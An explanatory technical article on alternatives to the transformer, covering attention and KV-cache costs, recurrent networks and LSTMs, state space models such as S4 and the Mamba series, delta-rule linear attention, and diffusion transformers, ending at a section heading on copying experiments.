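# Alternatives to the transformer: recurrent networks, state space models and diffusion transformers compared with current language models

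## What is a GPT-style transformer, and which of its parts can be replaced?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). Most large language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time, each conditioned on those before it. The network is usually a transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced this design when the best systems for translation and language modelling were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which process a sequence in order and carry forward a fixed-size memory called the state. The transformer has no such state. It uses attention, which lets each position in the text draw directly on other positions, however far away they are.

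Recurrence has since returned in new forms, including state space models (SSMs), whose linear state update lets training run in parallel. Diffusion transformers keep attention and generate by repeatedly removing noise from a corrupted sample. These designs replace different parts of the transformer, though people arguing about whether transformers can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, often group them together as alternatives. It therefore helps to start with the parts of the standard model.

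### One token's path through the network

The 2017 transformer had an encoder, which read the source sentence, and a decoder, which wrote the translation. GPT-style models keep only the decoder. Suppose such a model must continue the words "Marie Curie was born in". For simplicity, we will treat each word as one token and follow the last one, "in", through the model.

The model first looks up "in" in its embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. In the 2017 model this vector had 512 numbers; in large models it can have tens of thousands. Attention by itself ignores word order, so Vaswani and colleagues marked each token's position by adding values from sine and cosine waves to its embedding. Later models mark position in other ways.

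The vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96), each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query for "in" with the key of every token so far, converts these scores into weights that sum to one, and uses the weights to average the values. For all positions at once, the formula is

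$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would hamper learning.

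GPT-style transformers add a causal mask, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. Each token therefore attends only to itself and earlier tokens. A layer also runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. One head could give most of its weight to "Curie" while another gives most to "born".

The feed-forward part processes each position separately. In the original model, it expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and projects the result back to 512. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one interpretation of this step as a kind of memory lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the vector and the second adds the content associated with them.

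Neither part overwrites the vector; both add to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps that keep training stable, layer $l$ computes

$$x^{l}=x^{l-1}+\text{attention output}+\text{feed-forward output}$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, since the layers exchange information only through it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the model uses them to draw the next token, here perhaps "Warsaw".

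Attention is the only step in a GPT-style transformer that moves information from one position to another. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding feed-forward layers would not change this, because they too work on one position at a time. Any replacement for attention must also move information between positions, and a component that does this is called a sequence mixer.

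### Training runs in parallel, generation does not

The numbers in the learned matrices are the model's parameters. Kimi K3, which Kimi, the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. The training loss measures how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

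Pretraining adjusts the parameters step by step to lower this loss on a huge general body of text. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour, first with demonstrations of good answers and then usually with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass a program's checks.

During training, the model can predict token 501 without first generating token 500, because the true token 500 is already in the data and the causal mask hides everything after it. One pass over a 1,000-token passage therefore gives a prediction at every position, using a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do well. A classical RNN cannot do this because its state at token 500 depends on its state at token 499. Vaswani and colleagues showed that the number of steps a layer must perform one after another is constant for attention but grows with the length of the text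 for recurrence. They trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it still beat the best earlier English-to-German systems.

The model can process a prompt in parallel, but it must generate the reply one token at a time, because it needs each token as input for the next. A reply of 2,000 tokens therefore takes 2,000 passes through the network.

### What attention costs as the text grows

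With n tokens, each attending to itself and all earlier ones, a head has n(n+1)/2 pairs to score. That is about 525,000 pairs for 1,024 tokens and 537 million for 32,768 tokens, so every head in every layer makes roughly a thousand times as many comparisons for a text 32 times as long. Computation in the rest of the layer grows only in proportion to the length. The squared term hardly matters for short texts, but it matters a great deal for a model that reads a whole code repository. Vaswani and colleagues pointed out that attention took less computation than recurrence whenever a sentence had fewer tokens than its vectors had numbers, as was usual in translation. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, makes attention two to four times faster and its memory use linear in the length, but the amount of computation remains quadratic, as Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues note in *The End of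 Transformers?* (2025).

Memory becomes a burden during generation. Because of the causal mask, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change when a new token arrives, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at each step. Raschka, in *Beyond Standard LLMs*, gives the formula for its size: tokens times heads times head dimension, times two because there is both a key and a value, times the bytes per number. Take 32,768 tokens and 32 heads of dimension 128, with 2 bytes for each number:

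32,768 × 32 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes = 536,870,912 bytes = 512 MiB

This is the cache for one layer and one conversation. A model with 32 such layers would need 16 GiB. At about a million tokens, the length that Kimi K3 accepts, each layer would need 16 GiB. The model also has to read through the cache again for every token it produces.

Developers therefore shrink the cache. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several options at this same length. Sharing keys and values within groups of heads, with eight sets instead of 32, reduces the cache to 128 MiB. If the layer also attends only to the latest 4,096 tokens, the cache shrinks to 16 MiB, but the layer cannot directly access anything older. A recurrent layer keeps no such cache, only a state of about 1 MiB whatever the length of the text.

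### Mixer, generation procedure and training recipe

Building a language model involves three choices that the word "transformer" tends to lump together: the sequence mixer, the generation procedure with its training objective, and the training data and recipe. The last of these covers the text, the amount of computation, the optimiser settings and the post-training. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) separates the mixer from the generation procedure in much this way. It describes a mixer as a rule for how much each position takes from every other, and attention, RNNs and SSMs as different ways of arriving at those amounts. Whether the model then appends one token at a time or refines a whole sequence is a separate decision, and the loss function follows from it.

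RNNs and SSMs change the sequence mixer, and experiments have shown that the rest of the network can stay the same. *Zoology* (2023) compared mixers by varying only that component inside the LLaMA design, a standard transformer. Merrill and colleagues replaced three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, with recurrent layers and trained the resulting model from scratch. In *Priming*, Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues (2026) started with trained Qwen3 transformers, replaced half of their attention layers with SSM layers, and kept the embeddings, the feed-forward layers and the remaining attention. The version with 8 billion parameters needed fewer than 150 billion tokens of further training, compared with the 36 trillion used to train the original. This suggests that most of what a model has learned is not tied to its mixer.

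Diffusion transformers change the generation procedure and keep attention. LLaDA, a diffusion model for text, uses the architecture of Llama 3, an ordinary autoregressive transformer, without the causal mask. During training, a random share of the tokens is hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate a reply, it starts with every token hidden and fills them in over a number of rounds. In Raschka's example, a reply that would take an autoregressive model 2,000 steps takes 64 rounds.

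The two choices are separate, so they form a grid. Mamba and RWKV-7 in the table are recurrent language models, and a hybrid model mixes recurrent layers with ordinary attention layers.

| Sequence mixer | One token at a time | Repeated denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | GPT-3, Qwen3, Llama 3 | LLaDA, most diffusion transformers for images |
| Recurrence | Mamba, RWKV-7 | DiffuMamba |
| Hybrid | Olmo Hybrid, Kimi K3 | DiffuMamba-H |

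The right-hand column has recurrent entries because of *DiffuMamba* (Singh, Ostapenko and colleagues, 2025). It trained text diffusion models with attention, with Mamba layers and with a mixture of the two, on the same data and with the same objective, at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters. The Mamba versions matched the attention version on downstream tasks. The pure Mamba model needed less computation per token on long inputs, but it had 1.3 times as many parameters, so the comparison is not exactly equal.

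DiffuMamba also shows that the choices are not wholly independent. Mamba processes text in one direction, which suits a model that writes from left to right, but a denoiser needs context from both sides. Singh and colleagues therefore had to run one Mamba layer forwards and another backwards and add the results. Diffusion also complicates attention, because the representation of every token can change from one round to the next, so the model cannot simply reuse a KV cache.

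The models in every cell of the grid can share the same training data and most of the same training recipe. Olmo Hybrid comes close to this. It uses Olmo 3's data and most of its settings, with a few differences such as 30 heads instead of 32 and a larger batch size late in training. Even an identical recipe is not quite a neutral test, because one that engineers tuned on transformers may not be the best for a rival. Commercial releases are much harder to interpret. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) lists changes to K3 well beyond its recurrent layers. The model has different residual connections, no explicit position encoding in its attention layers, and a feed-forward part split into many "experts", of which only a few run for any given token. If such a model scores better than an older transformer, nobody can tell from the score alone whether the improvement comes from the mixer,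 the other parts or better data.

### The capabilities to compare

A comparison with current language models also needs a list of what those models can do, and the categories used by testing firms are a starting point. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index of nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The firm's overview page, *AI Model Evaluations*, sorts its tests into reasoning, knowledge, coding and agentic capabilities.

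Here "the capabilities of current language models" means those four and two more. Knowledge is what a model can state or apply without looking it up. Multi-step reasoning is solving problems in which each step builds on earlier ones, as in a proof. Coding is writing and repairing software. Agentic work is carrying out long tasks in which the model uses tools, observes the results and decides what to do next.

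The additions are in-context learning and long-context recall. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the input, without changing the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, tested this by placing typically 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt, and found that larger models made better use of them. Long-context recall means retrieving an exact item, such as a name or a line of code, from far back in the input. Neither has its own category in the firm's groupings, but both depend heavily on how a model stores what it has read, which changes when a fixed-size state replaces the KV cache.

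## How do recurrent networks and state space models remember what they have read?

A recurrent model has no KV cache, so it has to keep whatever it uses from earlier text in a fixed-size state. Recurrent designs differ mainly in what they erase from the state and what they write to it at each token. They also differ in whether the update is simple enough for a GPU to handle many tokens at once during training.

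### The classical RNN and the LSTM

Recurrent networks date from the 1980s. At token t, the simplest version computes

$$h_t=\tanh(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b)$$

where $x_t$ is the vector for the current token, $h_{t-1}$ is the old state, and W, U and b are learned. The function tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. To continue "Marie Curie was born in", the network updates h five times and predicts the next word from $h_5$ alone. If "Curie" is to influence the prediction, some trace of it has to survive three further updates.

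Such networks have trouble learning to preserve that trace. To adjust W, the training algorithm computes how a small change to the state at an early token would have changed the loss at a later one. By the chain rule, this effect is a product with one factor for every step in between. If each factor is 0.9, the product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if each is 1.1, it is about 13,800. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, analysed these problems, called vanishing and exploding gradients. A simple remedy for exploding gradients is to scale the gradient down whenever its norm passes a threshold. Vanishing gradients are harder to fix, because the network gets almost no signal that a word 100 tokens back mattered, so it does not learn to remember it.

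The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second memory vector c, the cell. In its now standard form, the update is

$$f_t,\,i_t,\,o_t=\sigma(\text{linear functions of }h_{t-1}\text{ and }x_t)$$

$$\tilde c_t=\tanh(W_ch_{t-1}+U_cx_t+b_c)$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here σ maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell is kept, the input gate i sets how much new content is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell the rest of the network can use. Each step back along the cell multiplies the gradient by f, so when f is close to 1, the gradient passes through hundreds of steps nearly unchanged. The original LSTM had no forget gate and fixed this factor at 1, which *A Critical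 Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) describes as its solution to vanishing gradients.

A popular simplification, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), uses one gate, $z_t$, to control both forgetting and writing: $h_t=(1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1}+z_t\odot\tilde h_t$. It replaces a fraction $z_t$ of the old state $h_{t-1}$ with new content $\tilde h_t$.

### Why a nonlinear update runs in order and a linear one need not

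The LSTM made long memories easier to learn, but training still went through the text one token at a time, since every gate depends on the previous state. The root of the problem is the nonlinearity. Take a linear update on a single number, $h_t=a_th_{t-1}+b_t$, and apply it twice:

$$h_2=a_2a_1h_0+(a_2b_1+b_2)$$

The result has the same form as a single step, with $a_2a_1$ in place of a and $a_2b_1+b_2$ in place of b. Two numbers can therefore summarise a stretch of text of any length, and a processor can compute the summaries of different stretches before it knows their starting states. It merges the summaries of tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those of tokens 3 and 4, then merges the results, and so on. This method, the parallel scan, takes about 10 rounds for 1,024 tokens, while a step-by-step calculation takes 1,024. The shortcut does not work when the update includes tanh. *A Unifying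 Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that composing two linear functions gives another linear function, while composing two nonlinear ones generally gives something more complicated.

After 2017, the transformer, which trains on all positions at once, replaced RNNs in language modelling. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) call this parallelism a key reason for the transformer's rapid adoption, but they show that RNNs can be trained in parallel too. Their method treats the states at all L positions as the unknowns in a system of L equations, which it solves with Newton's method. It guesses all the states, replaces the nonlinear equations with linear approximations around the guess, solves those with a parallel scan, and repeats. Three repetitions were enough for their networks. The method ran up to 665 times faster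 than a naive sequential implementation, and they used it to train LSTM and GRU variants with 7 billion parameters to a perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) comparable to that of similar transformers.

To do it, they had to simplify the networks so that each number in the state depends on its own past value and not on all the others. It has also been extremely difficult to make such methods work reliably below 32-bit precision, according to the thesis *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), whereas developers normally train large models with 16-bit numbers or smaller. Most recent recurrent language models keep the state update linear, which is easier.

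### From a differential equation to S4

State space models come from control theory and signal processing, where they describe systems that change continuously. An input x(t) drives a hidden state h(t), which produces an output y(t):

$$h'(t)=Ah(t)+Bx(t),\qquad y(t)=Ch(t)$$

Suppose the state is a single number and A is negative, so that the state decays when there is no input. Text arrives in separate tokens, so we need to know how the state changes over a step of some length Δ. Solving the equation over one step gives

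$$h(t+\Delta)=e^{\Delta A}h(t)+\int_0^{\Delta}e^{(\Delta-s)A}B\,x(t+s)\,ds$$

If the input stays constant at $x_t$ during the step, the integral is easy to evaluate, and the result is a linear recurrence:

$$h_t=a\,h_{t-1}+b\,x_t,\qquad a=e^{\Delta A},\qquad b=\frac{e^{\Delta A}-1}{A}B$$

Turning the continuous equation into steps this way is called discretization. With A = −1 and B = 1, a short step of Δ = 0.1 gives a = 0.905 and b = 0.095, so the state keeps most of its old value and takes in little of the new token. A long step of Δ = 2 gives a = 0.135 and b = 0.865, so the new token replaces most of the old value.

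S4, introduced in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021), turned this equation into a neural network layer. It runs a separate SSM on each entry of the token vector. Each SSM has a state of N numbers, so A becomes an N-by-N matrix. A full matrix would require too much computation, so S4 restricts A to a special structure. Most later versions make A diagonal, so each number in the state can decay at its own rate.

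S4 uses the same a and b at every token. Substituting the recurrence into itself gives

$$y_t=Cb\,x_t+Cab\,x_{t-1}+Ca^2b\,x_{t-2}+\dots$$

In S4, the weight on an earlier token depends only on how far back it is, so the model can be computed as a convolution, for which fast parallel algorithms have long existed. An S4 model can train as a convolution, when the whole text is available, and then generate as a recurrence, one step per token, with little compute per step. In *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022), Smith, Warrington and Linderman replaced the convolution with a parallel scan and the many separate state space models with a single larger one, and matched S4's efficiency.

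### Mamba: gates that depend on the token

Fixed weights suit audio better than text. In a sentence, an important name may come 5 or 50 tokens back, and a model that weights tokens only by distance cannot keep the name and drop the filler around it. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) tested this with selective copying, a task in which the model has to reproduce certain tokens placed at random positions among irrelevant ones. A network with S4 layers reached 18.3% accuracy. Making the layers' parameters depend on the input raised accuracy to 97.0%.

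In Mamba, the current token determines the step length Δ, the input weights B and the output weights C. A simple case makes clear what this does. Let the state be one number, with A = −1 and B = 1, and let z be a linear function of the token. Mamba computes the step length as $\Delta_t=\log(1+e^{z})$, which is always positive. Then

$$a_t=e^{-\Delta_t}=\frac{1}{1+e^{z}}=1-\sigma(z),\qquad b_t=1-a_t=\sigma(z)$$

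Writing $g_t$ for σ(z), the recurrence becomes

$$h_t=(1-g_t)\,h_{t-1}+g_t\,x_t$$

This is the GRU's gated update. The model can set the gate g near 0 to leave the state unchanged when it reads a filler word such as "um", or near 1 to clear the old state at the start of a new document.

The gates in a GRU depend on both the token and the previous state, while Mamba's depend only on the token. Mamba's design keeps the update linear in h, so the parallel scan still works. The drawback is that a layer's gates can't adjust what it stores based on what is already in its state, although in deeper layers $x_t$ already contains information about earlier tokens from the layers below.

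Because the weights now change from token to token, Mamba cannot train as a convolution. It can use the scan instead, but writing out the full state at every position would take N times as much memory as the layer's input. Gu and Dao's program keeps the state in the processor's small, fast memory and writes out only the layer's output. In the backward pass of training, it recomputes the intermediate states instead of storing them. Gu and Dao also merged the SSM and the feed-forward part into a single block, so a Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks.

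### Mamba-2 and the link to attention

Attention can also become a recurrence if we remove the softmax. Without it, the output at token t is the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the current query. We can regroup this sum:

$$y_t=\sum_{s\le t}(q_t\cdot k_s)\,v_s=\Big(\sum_{s\le t}v_sk_s^{\top}\Big)q_t=S_tq_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$$

Linear attention, which dates from 2020, keeps what it has read in a matrix S of fixed size. Each token adds the outer product of its value and key to S, and the model uses the token's query to read from the total.

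Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved that a slightly restricted version of Mamba's recurrence is the same kind of computation. Their model, Mamba-2, gives every number in a head's state the same decay $a_t$. Renaming its variables, with C as the query, B as the key and x as the value, the update is $S_t=a_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$. After three tokens, the output is

$$y_3=(q_3\cdot k_3)v_3+a_3(q_3\cdot k_2)v_2+a_3a_2(q_3\cdot k_1)v_1$$

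Each earlier value gets an attention score, and the decays since that token then shrink it. Stacking the outputs for all positions gives

$$Y=(L\odot QK^{\top})V,\qquad L=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\a_2&1&0\\a_3a_2&a_3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If every $a_t$ is 1, L is the ordinary causal mask and the formula is plain linear attention. With smaller values, L also acts as a position encoding, because it fades old tokens at a rate that depends on the text. The recurrence and the matrix formula compute the same function, but the amount of computation grows linearly with length for the recurrence and quadratically for the matrix formula. Dao and Gu also proved, as a partial converse, that masked attention of this kind can run as a recurrence with bounded memory only if its mask has the same algebraic structure as an SSM.

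The paper's title is broader than its theorem, which does not cover the softmax attention used in ordinary transformers. Softmax exponentiates each score. An exponentiated dot product equals an ordinary dot product between transformed queries and keys, but the transformed vectors need infinitely many entries. An exact recurrent version of softmax attention would therefore need an infinitely large state.

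The proof's practical benefit was faster training. Mamba's scan makes little use of matrix multiplication, the operation graphics processors do fastest. Mamba-2 cuts the text into blocks (64 tokens long in Dao and Gu's sample code), applies the attention formula inside each block and passes only the state from one block to the next. Total computation still grows in proportion to the text's length, and the layer runs two to eight times faster than Mamba's. That speed allowed states eight times as large or more, and in exchange Dao and Gu accepted the loss of separate decay rates within a head.

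### The delta rule

Linear attention and Mamba-2 both add new entries to their state, which can cause errors when a key comes up twice. Suppose a text gives a price as 3 and later corrects it to 5, and the model stores both under the same key. If the key is the number 1, the state after the first write is 3. Linear attention then adds 5, and a query for the price returns 8. Mamba-2 could first fade the old entry, but it would fade everything else in that head by the same factor.

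The delta rule first reads what the state already holds under the key. It then writes only the error e, the difference between the new value and what it read:

$$e_t=v_t-S_{t-1}k_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,e_tk_t^{\top}$$

Suppose the state returns 3 and the new value is 5, so the error is 2. At full correction strength, β = 1, the model adds 2 and the state then returns 5. With β = 0.5, the model adds only 1 and the state returns 4. DeltaNet is linear attention with this update rule.

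Real keys are vectors, and they can overlap. For example, a model might store 3 under the key (1, 0) and then 5 under the key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1 and points in a partly similar direction.

| | State after both writes | Query with first key (should be 3) | Query with second key (should be 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | (6, 4) | 6 | 6.8 |
| Delta rule, β = 1 | (4.92, 2.56) | 4.92 | 5 |

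The delta rule stores the newest item exactly, but this damages an older item unless their keys are at right angles. A head whose keys have 96 numbers, as in Olmo Hybrid, can store at most 96 keys that are all at right angles to each other.

The delta rule can also be interpreted as gradient descent. *SWGDN* (Song, 2026) treats the state as a small linear model that should map each key to its value, with the squared error $\tfrac12\lVert Sk_t-v_t\rVert^2$ as its loss. Each update is then one gradient step on the latest pair, with β as the learning rate. In this sense, a DeltaNet layer keeps training this small model while it processes the text, although the network's ordinary parameters stay fixed.

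### Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention

DeltaNet can correct an entry only when the same key, or one like it, comes up again. It has no way of clearing out the remains of a finished topic. Gated DeltaNet adds a decay $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, which the current token sets, as in Mamba-2:

$$S_t=\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$$

*LinearKV* (2026) compares Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Both multiply the whole state in a head by one number, but Gated DeltaNet also removes content in the direction of the current key.

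The decay still shrinks every entry of the state by the same factor. If the state is (3, 5) and α is 0.5, it becomes (1.5, 2.5). Kimi Delta Attention, from Moonshot's Kimi Linear model of 2025, gives each key dimension its own decay. With decays of 1 and 0.1, the same state becomes (3, 0.5), so the model keeps the first entry and mostly forgets the second. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) writes these designs in a common notation, in which each includes the previous one as a special case. If all of Kimi Delta Attention's decays are equal, it reduces to Gated DeltaNet, and if they are all 1, to DeltaNet. The paper also describes Gated DeltaNet-2, which has separate gates for how much old content the model removes and how much new content it writes. In the earlier versions, β controls both.

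The delta rule makes parallel training harder, because each write depends on what the state already contains. But the update is linear in the state, so it can still be computed with block-by-block algorithms like Mamba-2's.

### Mamba-3 and a state that rotates

In *Mamba-3*, Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) went back to the differential equation and gave Mamba-2 a more accurate discretization, a complex-valued state, and an update with several inputs and outputs at once.

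On discretization, they point out that the released code for Mamba and Mamba-2 does not use the formula for b derived above. It uses the simpler $b_t=\Delta_tB_t$, which amounts to estimating the integral from the end of the step alone. Mamba-3 estimates it from both ends, with a learned weighting λ between them:

$$h_t=\alpha_th_{t-1}+(1-\lambda_t)\Delta_t\alpha_tB_{t-1}x_{t-1}+\lambda_t\Delta_tB_tx_t$$

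Every update therefore mixes in the previous token as well as the current one. Most recurrent language models already do something similar with a short convolution over the last few tokens before the recurrence. The new discretization, together with added bias terms, made this convolution unnecessary. In models with 440 million parameters, both changes together lowered perplexity from 16.68 to 15.72, and putting the convolution back raised it slightly, to 15.85.

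The complex-valued state addresses a weakness that shows up in a very simple task, parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A natural way to compute it is to keep a number that starts at 1 and to multiply it by −1 at every one. Mamba-2 cannot do this, because its multiplier is the exponential of a real number and so is always positive. The exponential of an imaginary number, however, is a rotation, and $e^{i\pi}=-1$. With a two-dimensional state and R(θ) as rotation by the angle θ, parity is

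$$h_t=R(\pi x_t)\,h_{t-1}$$

A model can track parity, meaning whether a string has an odd or even number of ones, by rotating its state. In this example, the state starts at (1, 0), each 1 turns it by half a circle, and each 0 leaves it in place. The bits 1, 0, 1, 1 move the state to (−1, 0), leave it there, return it to (1, 0), and move it to (−1, 0) again. It ends at (−1, 0) because the number of ones is odd. The model learns how far to turn the state for each token. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short strings and tested them on longer ones. Mamba-3 scored 100% on parity, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without the rotation did no better than guessing.

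The rotation adds little computation, because rotating the state at every step gives the same outputs as leaving it unrotated and rotating the keys and queries by the accumulated angle. Many transformers already rotate their keys and queries to encode position, but the angles depend only on the position, not on the text.

DeltaNet-style models can instead get a negative multiplier by replacing β with 2β in the erasing term, as Merrill and colleagues did in Olmo Hybrid's Gated DeltaNet layers. With the key (1, −1)/√2, a state of (3, 5), β = 1 and nothing new to write, the ordinary rule removes the difference between the entries and leaves (4, 4). The doubled rule reverses the difference and gives (5, 3), swapping the two stored items. Gated DeltaNet with this extension also scored 100% on Lahoti and colleagues' parity test.

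Mamba-3's last change makes fuller use of the processor. To generate a token, a recurrent layer has to fetch its state from memory, update it and write it back. Lahoti and colleagues calculate that Mamba performs about 2.5 operations for each byte it moves, whereas an Nvidia H100 processor can do about 295 in the time it takes to move a byte. The processor is therefore idle for most of each step. In Mamba-2, each head writes one key–value product to its state per token. The multi-input, multi-output version of Mamba-3 writes four and also makes four reads, so it does up to four times as much computation on a state of the same size. Generation takes about as long as with Mamba-2, though training is slower. This version reached the same perplexity as Mamba-2 with half the state size.

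### RWKV-7 and xLSTM

Two other lines of work have led to similar designs. One is RWKV, which began as an attempt to build an RNN out of a simplified form of attention. RWKV-7 keeps a matrix state in each head and updates it with a generalised delta rule. Each channel has its own decay and correction strength, and the model can erase under one key and write under another.

xLSTM (2024) comes from a group that includes Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. It has two kinds of layer. The mLSTM layer replaces the cell vector with a matrix and computes its gates from the current token alone, which makes it parallel in training and very close to Mamba-2. The sLSTM layer keeps the old dependence of the gates on the previous output, so it still has to run in order.

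Apart from normalisation and other details, the linear members of the family differ in one line:

| Design | New state $S_t$ |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | $S_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$ |
| Mamba-2 | $a_tS_{t-1}+v_tk_t^{\top}$ |
| mLSTM | $f_tS_{t-1}+i_tv_tk_t^{\top}$ |
| DeltaNet | $S_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$ |
| Gated DeltaNet | $\alpha_tS_{t-1}(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$ |
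| Kimi Delta Attention | $S_{t-1}D_t(I-\beta_tk_tk_t^{\top})+\beta_tv_tk_t^{\top}$, with $D_t$ a diagonal matrix of decays |

### What a fixed-size state saves, and what it complicates

Each Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid has a fixed state of 1.05 MiB (30 heads, each with 96 by 192 numbers of 2 bytes). A full-attention layer with 32 heads of dimension 128 adds 16 KiB to its KV cache with every token, so its cache becomes larger than that state after about 67 tokens. For whole models with 1.5 billion parameters at a length of 128,000 tokens, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) reports 25.77 GB of cache for a transformer, compared with 20 MB of state for 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 26 MB for 24 Mamba-2 layers.

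The saving is greater in generation than in reading. In Lahoti and colleagues' timings, the transformer Llama-3.2-1B processed prompts faster than Mamba-3 at every length they tried, up to 16,384 tokens. With generation included, the two took about the same time at 512 tokens, but the transformer took seven times as long as Mamba-3 at 16,384.

A state is also harder to roll back than a cache. Many systems speed up generation by having a faster method draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the model rejects some of them, a transformer drops their entries from its cache. A recurrent layer has already blended the rejected tokens into its state, so the system must keep a copy of the state from before each drafted token. *TreeWY* (2026) calculates that for a Qwen3.5 hybrid with 35 billion parameters, checking three drafted tokens this way takes 120 MiB per conversation,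 four times the size of the state.

Recurrent states can also be more sensitive to rounding than the KV cache, which developers often store with fewer bits per number to save space. *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026) reports that in Qwen3.5 hybrids, storing the cache in 4 bits did almost no harm, while storing the Gated DeltaNet state in 4 bits raised the loss by about 1, which cuts the probability of the correct token by a factor of roughly 2.7. Even an 8-bit state reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 60% to 34.5%, unless the system carried each rounding error forward and corrected for it. With that correction, combining an 8-bit state with a 4-bit cache did no harm in the 4-billion-parameter model. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers tolerated a 4-bit state, which suggests that the fragility comes from the delta rule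 rather than from recurrence itself.

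## What can attention do that a fixed-size memory cannot, and the reverse?

A transformer can look up any earlier token in its KV cache. A recurrent model has a fixed-size state that, beyond some length, cannot hold everything that came before, which makes exact recall hard. But some recurrent models can keep track of a situation through any number of updates, which a transformer probably cannot do in a single pass over the text.

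### Why a fixed state cannot copy long strings

Suppose a model reads a random string and then a marker that tells it to repeat the string. A recurrent model has to write the copy from whatever state it is in when it reaches the marker. A state of b bits can take at most $2^b$ values, so the model has at most $2^b$ possible answers. But there are $D^L$ strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, and therefore

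$$\Pr(\text{correct copy})\le\frac{2^b}{D^L}$$

With a 10-bit state, a model can copy at most 1,024 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, or about 0.2%. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for every model with a fixed-size state. More computation per token does not raise this limit, and neither do more parameters, which are the same for every input and so cannot record the current one.

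The bound is loose for realistic models. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. By the same arithmetic, the 8.8 million bits in one recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid could store more than half a million tokens. Ordinary text is also easier to compress than random strings. In practice, a model is likely to fail well before it runs out of bits, because it has not learned to use them efficiently.

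A transformer can copy a string with a simple lookup. It takes the last few tokens it wrote, finds the same sequence in the original and outputs the token that followed it there. Jelassi and colleagues showed that two layers are enough. The first layer combines the last n tokens at each position into a single vector, and the second attends to the earlier position whose vector matches. The method can go wrong only if a sequence of n tokens occurs twice, which has a probability below $L^2/D^n$ in a random string of length L drawn from D possible tokens. For 300 random letters and n = 5, that is less than 0.8%. The network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length. The KV cache grows in proportion to the length, but the counting argument shows that any model that copies needs about that much memory.

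### The copying experiments

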